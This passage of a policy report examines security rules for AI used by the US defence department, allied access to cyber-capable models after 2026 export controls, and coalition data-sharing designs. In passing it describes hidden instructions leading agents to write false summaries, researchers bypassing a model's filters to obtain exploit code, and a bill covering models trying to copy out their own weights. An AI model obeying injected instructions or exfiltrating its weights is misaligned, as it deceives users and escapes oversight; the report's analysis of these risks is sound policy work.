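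In October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on responsible AI, a subject related to security. In *Artificial Intelligence*, it found that DoD's AI office had problems with collaboration and staffing in this work. DoD had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. A single use case can cover many agents, so a security team can't determine what each agent can access from an inventory of use cases.

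Meanwhile, CMMC, the programme Congress wanted DoD to build on, is under review. On 13 July 2026, seven months after section 1513 became law, DoD suspended the programme's second phase, including the independent assessments. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) says contractors must still assess themselves and protect federal data. A task force had 60 days to review the programme. In late October it outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). An extension for AI will be hard to write until DoD decides what CMMC will become.

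### One control, adapted to AI

Existing cybersecurity rules can also be adapted to AI. NIST keeps a catalogue of more than 1,000 security controls, SP 800-53, and can adapt it with an overlay. An overlay specifies which controls apply to one kind of system, how strictly they apply, and what they mean for that system. NIST proposed overlays for AI agents in August 2025, and has also proposed them for generative AI assistants, predictive models and companies that develop AI.

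DoD's 2025 *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* keeps the process set out in the department's Risk Management Framework and adapts it to the risks of AI. Under that framework, staff judge how sensitive a system is, select controls, put them in place and test them. A senior official decides whether to authorise the system, and staff monitor it afterwards. In September 2025, however, DoD announced a replacement for the framework that relies more on automation and continuous monitoring, so the guide will need updating to match.

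Least privilege is a control that gives people and programs only the access they need for their tasks. The table shows an example, not NIST's wording, of how an overlay could apply it to model weights.

| Question | Ordinary file server | Server that holds model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection? | The files and their backups | Also snapshots from training, compressed copies and adapters |
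| Who may read the files? | Staff who need them, and administrators | The software that runs the model, and people only with a second person's approval |
| What does the log record? | Who opened which file | Also how much data left the server |
| Do users without file access matter? | Hardly, since they can't open the files | Yes, because enough answers can reveal the model's abilities |

Most of this is an ordinary rule applied more strictly, which supports the view that existing controls cover AI. Only the last row adds a different kind of problem. But "least privilege" doesn't explicitly require a company to count compressed copies or measure outgoing data, so a contractor could honestly report compliance without doing either. For weights, I think the existing controls are mostly the right kind, but that no rule applies them to the right files on the right company's servers.

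The same method doesn't work for a model's behaviour, because an agent with the correct permissions can still write a false summary if a hidden instruction leads it to. DoD would need a test with a pass mark, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed, and would have to repeat it for every new model. A CMMC Level 2 certificate lasts three years, while GenAI.mil's users can get a new model within months. Access controls go out of date more slowly, so it makes sense to check them less often than the model's behaviour.

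### What compliance costs

The cost argument is based largely on CMMC. The Small Business Administration put the cost at about $593,800 for a firm that needs an independent certificate and $388,600 for one that assesses itself. These figures come from *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a timeline by Secureframe, which sells compliance software. DoD said such costs were forcing innovative companies out of defence work.

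Suspending the independent assessments saves a firm $205,200, about 35% of the bill. The other 65% is the cost of self-assessment, which remains compulsory. The SBA's figures are therefore good evidence that ordinary cybersecurity rules are expensive for small firms, but they are weak evidence about rules for AI, whose cost they don't measure.

DoD also had too few assessors. In the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the assessors could not finish the necessary assessments by November. Secureframe counts roughly 100 approved assessors and more than 120,000 affected small businesses. If all of those businesses needed an assessment, each assessor would have about 1,200 to do. By the end of March 2026, only 1,074 companies had a Level 2 certificate. An AI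 framework that relied on the same assessors would add to the same backlog and require skills that few of them were hired for.

Some of the cost comes from how DoD labels information. The SBA's advocacy office said small firms' "most frequently cited concern" was uncertainty about which information is controlled. When labels are unclear, a main contractor may impose the full requirements on suppliers that will never see controlled information. Clearer labels would save these suppliers money without weakening any security control.

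*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than half of the about 1,100 responses to DoD's request for comments favoured the pause. Companies that found CMMC burdensome had the most reason to respond, so this is weak evidence of what contractors in general think. Universities also asked for flexibility, as *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) explains.

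The defenders of CMMC also have a stake in it. Katie Arrington, a former DoD chief information officer who helped create the programme, argued against loosening it in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, called the use of private assessors "the converse of bureaucracy". In December a Florida assessment firm sued DoD for suspending the checks without public rulemaking, as DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues (2026) reported in *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*.

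These arguments apply very differently to a leading AI developer and a 20-person supplier. Leading developers can pay for strict controls on their weights, and DoD has only a few of them to check. DoD could reserve its strictest rules for these developers, which could protect the models most worth stealing without pushing small firms out. A 20-person firm that hosts an open model has no secret weights to protect, so it could face a short list of requirements about tampering and access to documents.

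### How often companies break the rules they have

Contractors don't always follow the existing rules, which is the best evidence for the first view. Secureframe reports that LOGZONE, an Alabama company, paid $507,144 in June 2026 to settle allegations that it had not met the cybersecurity requirements of two Navy contracts. Government assessors scored it −170 on a scale from −203 to 110. Requiring such a company to meet an AI standard as well would achieve little until it follows the existing rules.

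Two industry surveys found a similar problem on a larger scale. According to *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026), contractors had become more confident about their compliance, but their ability to prove it had not kept pace. Both surveys came from companies that sell security products or services to contractors, so they have a commercial interest in gloomy results. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt self-assessment, which DoD now mainly relies on.

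GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker broke into several devices, reportedly with stolen credentials. The devices had weak passwords and no multifactor login, so ordinary controls would probably have stopped the attack. But the case doesn't show that the same controls would protect an AI model, because the attacker was using AI against ordinary devices.

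Davies objects to the checks themselves. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said in September, because an assessment describes a company on one day while threats keep changing. That is a reason to monitor continuously, but not to stop using independent assessors. A company that checks itself once a year also assesses its security on only one day, and it has an incentive to make the results look good.

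### Bills to require reports of stolen weights

DoD may never learn of a theft of weights from a developer's own servers under the present reporting rules. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed to change that on 2 June 2026 with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656, 2026). In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a separate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, from Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Neither bill appears to have become law.

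| | S. 4656 | Banks and Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Suppliers of "frontier" models, as designated by DoD | Companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, among other conditions |
| Theft of weights | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour | Within 7 days | Within 7 days |
| Routine disclosure | Not in the reporting section | Security practices and who can access the weights, certified as accurate at least every 90 days |
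| Other provisions | Limits on AI in nuclear targeting, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | Voluntary security guidance |

S. 4656 covers incidents involving any model the contractor has developed, not just the copy it supplies to DoD, so a theft from OpenAI's commercial servers would count. The bill also covers attempts by a model to copy its own weights out, and the poisoning of training data or of documents a model retrieves. DoD would have to tell the armed services committees within seven days of receiving a report.

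A duty to report costs much less than a duty to install new equipment, because a company that has had no incident has little to do. The weakness of S. 4656 is the volume of reports it could produce, since it covers attempts by foreign adversaries to get sensitive information as well as successful thefts, and a large developer may see such attempts every day. The bill requires DoD to issue guidance with examples, which could set a sensible threshold for reporting. The reports would also list weaknesses useful to spies, so DoD would have to protect them as carefully as the models.

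I think Banks and Gillibrand's bill is more likely to end up in law because it has a sponsor from each party and, as Vincent describes it, avoids the fight over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its threshold would probably cover the agreements DoD made with four AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, if the law counted the maximum value rather than the money spent.

### British and Australian rules

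Britain and Australia also start from general cybersecurity rules. British defence suppliers follow Defence Standard 05-138, which sets four levels of protection according to the risk of the contract. A certification scheme launched in 2025 lets outside assessors check suppliers against the standard. The Ministry of Defence issued a separate directive for its own AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. Britain also published a voluntary code of practice on AI security in January 2025, with 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal.

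Australian companies that handle classified defence work join the Defence Industry Security Program. Its cyber requirements draw on the Essential Eight, a government list of basic measures such as patching, backups and multifactor login. Australia's general security manual now includes advice on language-model applications, including how to defend them against common attacks.

Neither country appears to require defence suppliers to protect model weights to a specific standard, as section 1513 would. They have less need to, because the leading American developers keep their weights mainly on servers outside both countries' control. But a supplier that sells the same AI application to all three governments must already comply with three general cybersecurity schemes, and adding three different AI standards would raise its costs and might not improve protection. If DoD writes its framework as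 an overlay on NIST's catalogue, the other two governments could match its controls to their own much more easily.

### Incident data that would settle the dispute

Supporters of both views make claims about why attacks succeed, and DoD could test those claims. For each serious incident involving an AI system, investigators would record which controls the rules required, which of them were working, and whether those controls could have stopped the attack. They would then put the incident in one of four groups.

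| What investigators find | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A required control was missing or broken | Better enforcement of existing rules |
| An existing control would have worked, but the rules didn't cover that system | Wider scope, with the same controls |
| Every relevant control worked and the attack still succeeded | New standards for AI |
| Nobody can establish the cause | Better logging |

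If 90 of 100 incidents fell into the first group, DoD should spend its money on assessors rather than change the rules. If 40 fell into the third, even perfect compliance would leave many incidents unprevented. The results could easily differ by type of attack, with stolen weights mostly in the first two groups and hidden instructions mostly in the third, so DoD should publish results for each type if it can.

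Investigators should classify each incident without knowing which policy their superiors prefer. DoD should count incidents per system in use, as it would when comparing sealed and connected networks. Attacks that nobody notices won't be counted, so hidden instructions will look rarer than they are.

S. 4656 would supply much of this information. A contractor would have to report how the attacker got in and whether anyone had copied or altered the weights, training data or safety systems. However, it wouldn't have to say whether it was complying with the existing rules at the time. DoD could add that question without changing the bill, which lets the defense secretary request other information. Without the answer, reports of stolen weights would not show whether the existing rules, properly applied, would have prevented the thefts.

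## Which allies may use the most capable models

Rules for contractors protect a model from theft, but governments also have to decide which friendly countries may use it. In 2026 this decision mostly concerned models that can find and exploit software flaws, and the US government changed its position several times.

### The case for national control

Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find software flaws. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test. Officials therefore have good reason to want American systems repaired before anyone else gets the model. The White House later gave this reason for making partners wait, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From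 British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

Each additional user adds another route to misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation with access has a 2% chance per year that a hacker or a dishonest employee abuses its account. With 40 organisations, the chance of at least one such case in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. With 400, it is almost certain. This is a reason to keep the list short, but it applies to another American bank as much as to the Estonian defence ministry. To justify restricting access by nationality, officials would have to show that foreign organisations are easier to compromise or harder to hold to account. The second is plausible, since US prosecutors can't easily charge an employee of a foreign ministry.

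The risk of weight theft is a weaker reason to exclude allies who use the model only through an API, because they do not hold a copy of the weights. However, an intruder who gets into an ally's account could still misuse the model's answers or use them to train another model (distillation).

Supporters of control add that the necessary law already exists. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that they are meant for products with both civilian and military uses, such as a leading AI model. On this view, if officials think foreigners could unlock the model's hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical questions later.

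### The case for allied access

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies warned that leading AI models would transform offensive hacking within months. They told leaders to "act now" and urged Western companies to use AI in their defences (Berger, 2026, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*). That day, a US order barred citizens of the other four Five Eyes countries from two of the best models for cyber defence.

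Allies also share networks and buy much of the same commercial software. If a Polish agency can't find a flaw in its own systems, an attacker may use that flaw to reach a network that Poland shares with the United States. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, told Politico that every capability available to adversaries is also available to allies if they move first.

The other complaint is about planning. A staff that relies on a model for defence has to train people, connect tools and test procedures. If another government can withdraw the model overnight, the staff must also pay to keep its old methods ready. DoD made much the same complaint about Anthropic when the department refused to let a supplier veto military operations.

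### Who decided, and for how long

| 2026 | Decision | Who made it | Authority | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Only about 40 organisations get Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Its right to choose customers | Anthropic released a filtered model of the same class on 9 June |
| 12 June | No foreign national may use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Export regulations | 18 days |
| By 24 June | Parts of the NSA lose Mythos 5 | White House | Limits on the model's use | Possibly until 26 June |
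| Late June | Only approved partners get GPT-5.6 at first | Two White House offices | A request to OpenAI | Until a wider release |
| September | Britain's institute gets no early access | Office of the National Cyber Director | A request to developers | At least 17 days, going by press reports |
| November | OpenAI announces NATO's access to its cyber models | OpenAI | Its own access programme | Already in use by 17 November |

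### April: Anthropic chooses the users

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, and offered it to about 40 companies and organisations, at least two of them in the US government. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported that the NSA was testing the model, although the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Most organisations with access used the model to look for flaws in their own systems.

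Allied governments wanted the same opportunity. According to Stanciuc, EU institutions openly demanded access, but only a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations at first. A European ministry seeking access had to persuade a company in San Francisco at this stage, and by July it would also have to persuade the White House.

### June: eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong filters against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a small group of vetted defenders could use it.

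Three days later, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

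A military system with attribute-based access control could have blocked only foreign users and kept American users online. That would have helped DoD, but British officers would still have lost access that evening.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the cause. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's filters and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration.

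Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it. If the result is right, the order denied allies an ability that they and their enemies could get from a Chinese company. Loveless's argument for stopping access first still has some force, because officials could not have known this on the first evening, but it would justify a pause of a few days better than one of 18 days.

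In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised US agencies earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass its filters, and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

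The restrictions also cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 24 June. Two days later, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" that covered major US firms and government agencies, so the interruption may have been short.

Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the exemption also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees. A French engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5, but the French government's cyber agency could not. Lutnick had in effect replaced a nationality test with an employer test. The new test makes more sense for security, since an employer can vet and dismiss people, but it did not give allied governments access.

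The US Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5, the filtered model, returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to US organisations, though Anthropic promised to work with the government on access for international partners. When NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 July, their governments could use Fable 5 again, but most were still waiting for Mythos 5.

### Whether using a model is an export

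Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a specific leading model.

The order's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreigners. A British cyber agency therefore faced the same ban as a Chinese intelligence service. Commerce also cited a better-fitting law, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

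Under US export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But a person who asks Fable a question sees only an answer, never the weights or the source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

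The government could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, so access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The analogy isn't perfect, because large-scale distillation has apparently produced competitive models. But that danger would justify limiting bulk use, not barring a Canadian officer from asking a single question.

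Handing over the weights probably does count as a release, so the US government has firm legal control over whether an ally may install a copy of an American model. Its control over whether that ally may query a model hosted in Virginia is doubtful. A company sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

### July to October: requests to the developers

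Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had also asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. No US administration had made such a request before a launch. An executive order earlier that month had invited companies to give the government new models up to 30 days before their wider release, according to Gizmodo.

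By mid-July, both companies needed government approval for the partner lists of their cyber programmes, according to CNBC's sources, cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House called participation voluntary, but a developer that had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's product might not regard it as voluntary.

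In August, officials finalised a voluntary framework for testing models, but they had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Secrecy may help testers, but it makes planning harder for allies, who can't tell how long an American review will take or which tests a model must pass.

In September, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico for the request and Bloomberg for a British official's confirmation. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new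 AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

A senior US official said the request was justified "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But in the spring, OpenAI provided GPT-5.4-Cyber to both the American and British institutes, and the British institute helped test Fable 5 before its launch. The official may have meant the policy since June.

The reason given, that US systems should be secure first, also applies poorly to the institute. It is a civilian body that looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and its findings help protect American users too. Withholding a model from it for a few weeks removes one possible source of leaks but prevents an experienced team from testing the model during that time.

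On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the story with no immediate comment from Trump's representatives or the companies, so at that point it rested on the Telegraph's account alone. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian summary of the Telegraph article, adds that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. Britain also had a well-funded institute to offer, and an ally with neither that nor a minister to argue for it might have waited longer.

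### November: OpenAI's models at NATO

OpenAI announced on 17 November that it was providing NATO's core institutions with advanced cybersecurity models through the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) describes them as the company's most advanced cybersecurity models. NATO had already used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, so the access began before the announcement.

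OpenAI made the grant through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders. If the approval system that CNBC described in July was still in place, the US government must have approved the grant. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) lists other recipients, including the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry. The recipients extended well beyond the Five Eyes, whose members OpenAI had begun briefing in April.

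The number of tokens measures activity, and an agent that rereads the same file at every step uses many. ENISA's results are more informative. It found four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions, all of which have fixes available. In a separate review of 27 software projects by ENISA and the EU's computer emergency team, maintainers confirmed 95% of 88 possible flaws as genuine. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, notes that the percentage covers only issues the maintainers assessed. The review used several companies' models, and the confirmation rate doesn't measure how many flaws they all missed. Still, the review is decent evidence that allied defenders can use such models effectively.

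The volume also creates a security problem. One per cent of NATO's busiest month is 3 billion tokens, and US agencies measure the Chinese distillation campaigns in billions. An intruder with a NATO account could distil a model without noticeably changing the total, so OpenAI would have to examine the content of the requests to detect it.

### OpenAI's tiers

NATO's access depends on Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme OpenAI introduced in early 2026 that falls between an open model and a closed list. Its principle, set out in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), is that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Anyone can use a version with strong filters. People and organisations that prove their identity and pass vetting can use a version that refuses fewer requests.

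Suppose three users ask a model to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The table shows roughly what would happen under each design.

| User | Open model | Tiered access | Closed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous person | Gets the code | The filter should block the request | No access |
| Danish water company | Gets the code | Gets help with repairs, and possibly the code after vetting | No access unless listed |
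| NATO cyber team | Gets the code and can keep the model | Gets the code, and OpenAI can end access | Gets the code if listed |

The main reason for having tiers is that they could extend access to users such as local water utilities, an example given by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Attackers might well target these utilities, but a list of 40 large organisations would leave most of them out. Governments go through the same vetting as companies, so an allied ministry doesn't need a special agreement to apply.

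The weak point of the lower tier is its filter. Anthropic, which used a similar design with Fable 5, concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to tricks for getting around such filters. In the upper tier, vetting establishes who holds an account but not why an employee asks for a particular exploit. OpenAI says it also extended its cyber tools through more than 35 partner products and services in September. Users reach the tools through these partners, so OpenAI has to rely partly on the partners' identity checks.

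OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* lists "democratizing cyber defense" among its aims, and its full action plan adds "preserving visibility and control in deployment". Tiers serve both aims. They also deal with misuse more precisely than a ban by nationality, because OpenAI can cut off one account that misuses a model and leave the rest of the country connected. They don't solve the planning problem, because OpenAI can still withdraw a tier and Washington can still tell it to. Allies could ask for contracts that guarantee a weaker fallback model and, say, 90 days' notice of withdrawal unless their own staff have misused the model. Such a contract would bind OpenAI, but it would not prevent Commerce from sending another letter.

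### France's models and "Australian eyes only"

An ally can avoid this dependence by using a model from its own country. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral. The agreement lets the forces and several defence agencies use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. The US government cannot switch those models off, although they probably run on American chips and are less capable than the leading American models.

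France signed the agreement five months before the export controls, so the controls can't have caused it. Its cyber agency also accepted access from OpenAI. France apparently wants a national model for work that must not be interrupted and American models for work that needs the most capable ones. This is a sensible precaution for a country with a developer like Mistral, but most NATO members don't have such a developer.

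Australia is considering a different solution. In early September Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said he wanted Anthropic to find a "second home" there, citing political stability and Five Eyes membership among its attractions. Lowy Institute's *Why "Australian AIs only" is harder than it sounds* asks what would make a model Australian. Australia already marks some secrets AUSTEO (Australian eyes only), and the marking works well for documents.

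A model trained on AUSTEO reports is harder to classify. The training might make it better at recognising an enemy submarine, but nobody could identify which report caused the improvement. Under the strict rule that a model inherits the restrictions on its training documents, the whole model would be AUSTEO. That rule would limit who may use the model, but it wouldn't determine who supplies the next one.

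Lowy compares this with the F-35 fighter, which Australia owns but can't use fully without continual software updates. Australia and Britain set up a laboratory in the United States to prepare data for their aircraft. AI models change much faster, and Lowy warns that Australia could negotiate perfect access to a model today and find within six months that the important abilities were in a newer one.

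A fixed copy on an air-gapped Australian network would at least keep working if relations worsened, as Claude did on DoD's networks. But Australia would probably need American permission to receive the weights, both initially and for each new version. It would also have to train each new version on Australian secrets again. Data centres in Australia would make this easier but wouldn't change who owns the base model.

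### Measuring leaks and lost allies

Supporters of restriction need to show that allied users are riskier than American ones. Developers could count confirmed cases of misuse and stolen accounts per 100 organisations per year for each country and tier. Since the worst cases may go unnoticed, developers could also hire one team of attackers to try to obtain exploit code through ten American and ten allied organisations, with the same budget for each. If the team succeeded equally often in both groups, nationality would be the wrong basis for restricting access.

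Restricting access to a model is also useful only if downloadable models take a while to catch up. Testers could measure this delay by giving the same hacking tasks each month to the best model that anyone can download. If that model matched a restricted one after four months, keeping an ally out for longer would protect very little. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the White House's review covers only closed models, so it leaves out the ones that anyone can download.

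Researchers could test whether restrictions drive allies away by comparing what allied agencies spend on American, national and Chinese models before and after June 2026. They would have to allow for a shift that was already under way, as in France, and could do so by looking at spending on American cloud storage, which Washington did not restrict. If the American share of spending fell by 20 percentage points for models and by 5 for storage, the restrictions might explain about 15 of the 20 points.

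It is too early for such figures, since defence contracts take months or years. The evidence so far suggests that allies have not stopped using American models. NATO and the French, German and Polish cyber agencies were still using OpenAI's models after the events of June and September. They may simply have had no equally capable alternative, in which case it will not be clear whether they will stay until a European or open model is good enough for the work.

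## Sharing AI systems and data inside a coalition

Officers in a coalition at war have to query the same AI system and get answers that draw on several nations' information. This requires more than giving each country access to a model. The French, German and Polish cyber agencies, for example, can each use OpenAI's models without sharing any files with one another.

Suppose a German officer in a NATO headquarters is moving a tank brigade across Lithuania and asks an AI assistant which bridges will carry a 60-tonne tank. Lithuanian engineers surveyed the bridges last year, a US satellite photographed them yesterday, and a British team has reported a damaged pier on one of them. A language model could combine this information in seconds, but getting all of it to the same model is hard.

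### Why the reports stay apart

The three nations label documents differently and keep classified information on separate networks. Each has its own login system, so the American archive has no record of the German officer. Each nation's security authority also accredits its own systems, formally deciding whether a system is safe enough for a given level of information. It doesn't have to accept another nation's decision, so a model that has passed American tests may have to be tested again from the start in Germany.

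A nation that shares a secret normally keeps the right to decide who else may see it, and a summary takes on the restrictions of every report behind it. AI makes this old obstacle to sharing worse, because an assistant that reads more reports will tend to write summaries that fewer allies may see. Suppose Germany may see 90% of the American reports on Lithuania, and an American analyst has an assistant write a summary. If the restricted reports turn up at random, a summary of five reports has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being releasable to Germany, and a summary of 20 has a 12% chance. Real restrictions cluster by subject, so the true chances would not follow this formula exactly.

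*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) predicted that AI might worsen existing barriers to multinational operations. It recommended international agreements and common standards as the remedy, and most of the technical solutions depend on them.

### Federated identity

Federated identity is an arrangement in which one organisation accepts user identities and attributes vouched for by another. For the German officer it would work roughly like this:

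1. The officer logs in to the German defence ministry's identity service with a German smart card.
2. The service issues a signed statement of the officer's nationality, clearance and post. The statement names the system it is meant for and expires within minutes.
3. The coalition's system checks the signature against its list of trusted national services.
4. It converts the German attributes into its own, for example GEHEIM into SECRET, and ignores any it has not agreed to accept.
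5. Its access policy then treats the officer like any other user.

The 31 other countries don't have to create accounts for a German officer, and when the officer retires, Germany closes one account and the officer's access ends everywhere.

The weak point is the key that signs the statements. A thief who has it can sign a statement for a made-up German general, and the coalition's system will accept it. The Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds breach of 2020 forged logins this way on some of their victims' networks. A coalition can limit the damage by accepting each nation's key only for statements about that nation's own people. A thief with the German key could then reach everything that Germans are allowed to see, but nothing else.

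The fourth step also requires the Americans to decide whether they trust the German background investigation behind a German clearance, which software can't decide for them.

### Mapping one nation's labels to another's

NATO has a common format for labels, but a common format doesn't make the levels match.

| NATO | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSMIC TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | STRENG GEHEIM |
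| NATO SECRET | SECRET | SECRET | GEHEIM |
| NATO CONFIDENTIAL | CONFIDENTIAL | None since 2014 | VS-VERTRAULICH |
| NATO RESTRICTED | No classified equivalent | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | VS-NUR FÜR DEN DIENSTGEBRAUCH |

If each of NATO's 32 members translated its labels directly into every other member's, the alliance would need 992 one-way tables. Translating through NATO's own scale takes 64, because each member needs one table into that scale and one out of it.

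Translating classification labels between allies still causes problems when their scales don't match. Britain has no equivalent of NATO CONFIDENTIAL, so a British system that receives a report with that label has to round it up or down. Rounding down exposes the report to people who shouldn't have it. Rounding up is safer, but if Britain then sends the report to Germany, it may arrive as NATO SECRET even though its contents haven't changed. Systems can avoid this by keeping the original label beside the translated one and always translating from the original.

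Special handling rules are harder to translate between national systems than lists of countries, because a country code means the same thing everywhere. If a British system doesn't recognise an American codeword, it has to block the document because it can't determine how important the codeword is.

### A shared enclave

A coalition can set up a separate network with its own servers, model and document store instead of connecting its members' national archives. To share the bridge survey, a Lithuanian official decides to release it, a cross-domain solution checks the file and passes it across, and the coalition's software labels it. The German officer's assistant searches only the documents that nations have put on this network, so it can't leak an American report that was never transferred there.

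Coalitions were using this kind of network before language models existed. In Afghanistan, allied units struggled for years with separate national systems until the coalition adopted a common network, the Afghanistan Mission Network, in 2010. Nations connected their own systems to it under agreed rules. NATO later made this approach a standing programme, Federated Mission Networking, so that the next coalition wouldn't have to build a network from nothing.

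However, the enclave holds only what someone has remembered and agreed to release. An American disclosure officer may still not have approved yesterday's satellite image when coalition forces need it.

### An answer without the source or the model

The United States could also keep its reports and its model at home and let allies send questions through an API. To be safe, the interface should return a fixed form and not free text:

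1. The German officer's question goes to an American gateway, along with the signed statement of identity.
2. The American system searches all its reports on the bridge, including the ones no foreigner may read.
3. The model fills in a form with the number of the bridge, a date, and "yes", "no" or "unknown".
4. A filter rejects any output that doesn't fit the form, and the gateway returns the rest.

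A form with three possible answers cannot include an informant's name, but repeated questions can still reveal secrets. Suppose the Americans know from a secret source where an enemy missile launcher is, and will tell allies only whether a given area is in danger. Ten well-chosen questions would be enough to place the launcher in one of 1,024 squares on a map. The gateway therefore has to count related questions per country, not just per person, because ten German officers could ask one each. The questions also show the Americans where the Germans intend to go.

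An answer with no source attached is also hard to weigh. Suppose an American and a British system each have an 80% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question that began as an even bet. If their reports are independent and agree, the chance that they are right rises to 94%. But if both systems relied on the same satellite picture, the second report adds nothing and the chance is still 80%. The form should therefore include a code that stands for the underlying source without revealing it, so that the officer can at least see when two answers share a source.

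| Design | What the owner gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Federated identity with mapped labels | Reports, to allied users who meet the policy | A stolen national key, or a wrong label |
| Shared enclave | Copies of the reports it chooses to release | Missing and late material |
| Answer-only interface | Short answers | Secrets pieced together from many questions, and answers nobody can check |

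Most real systems combine these designs. An enclave still needs logins and labels, and an answer-only interface needs to know which country is asking.

### AIDA and the Google cloud

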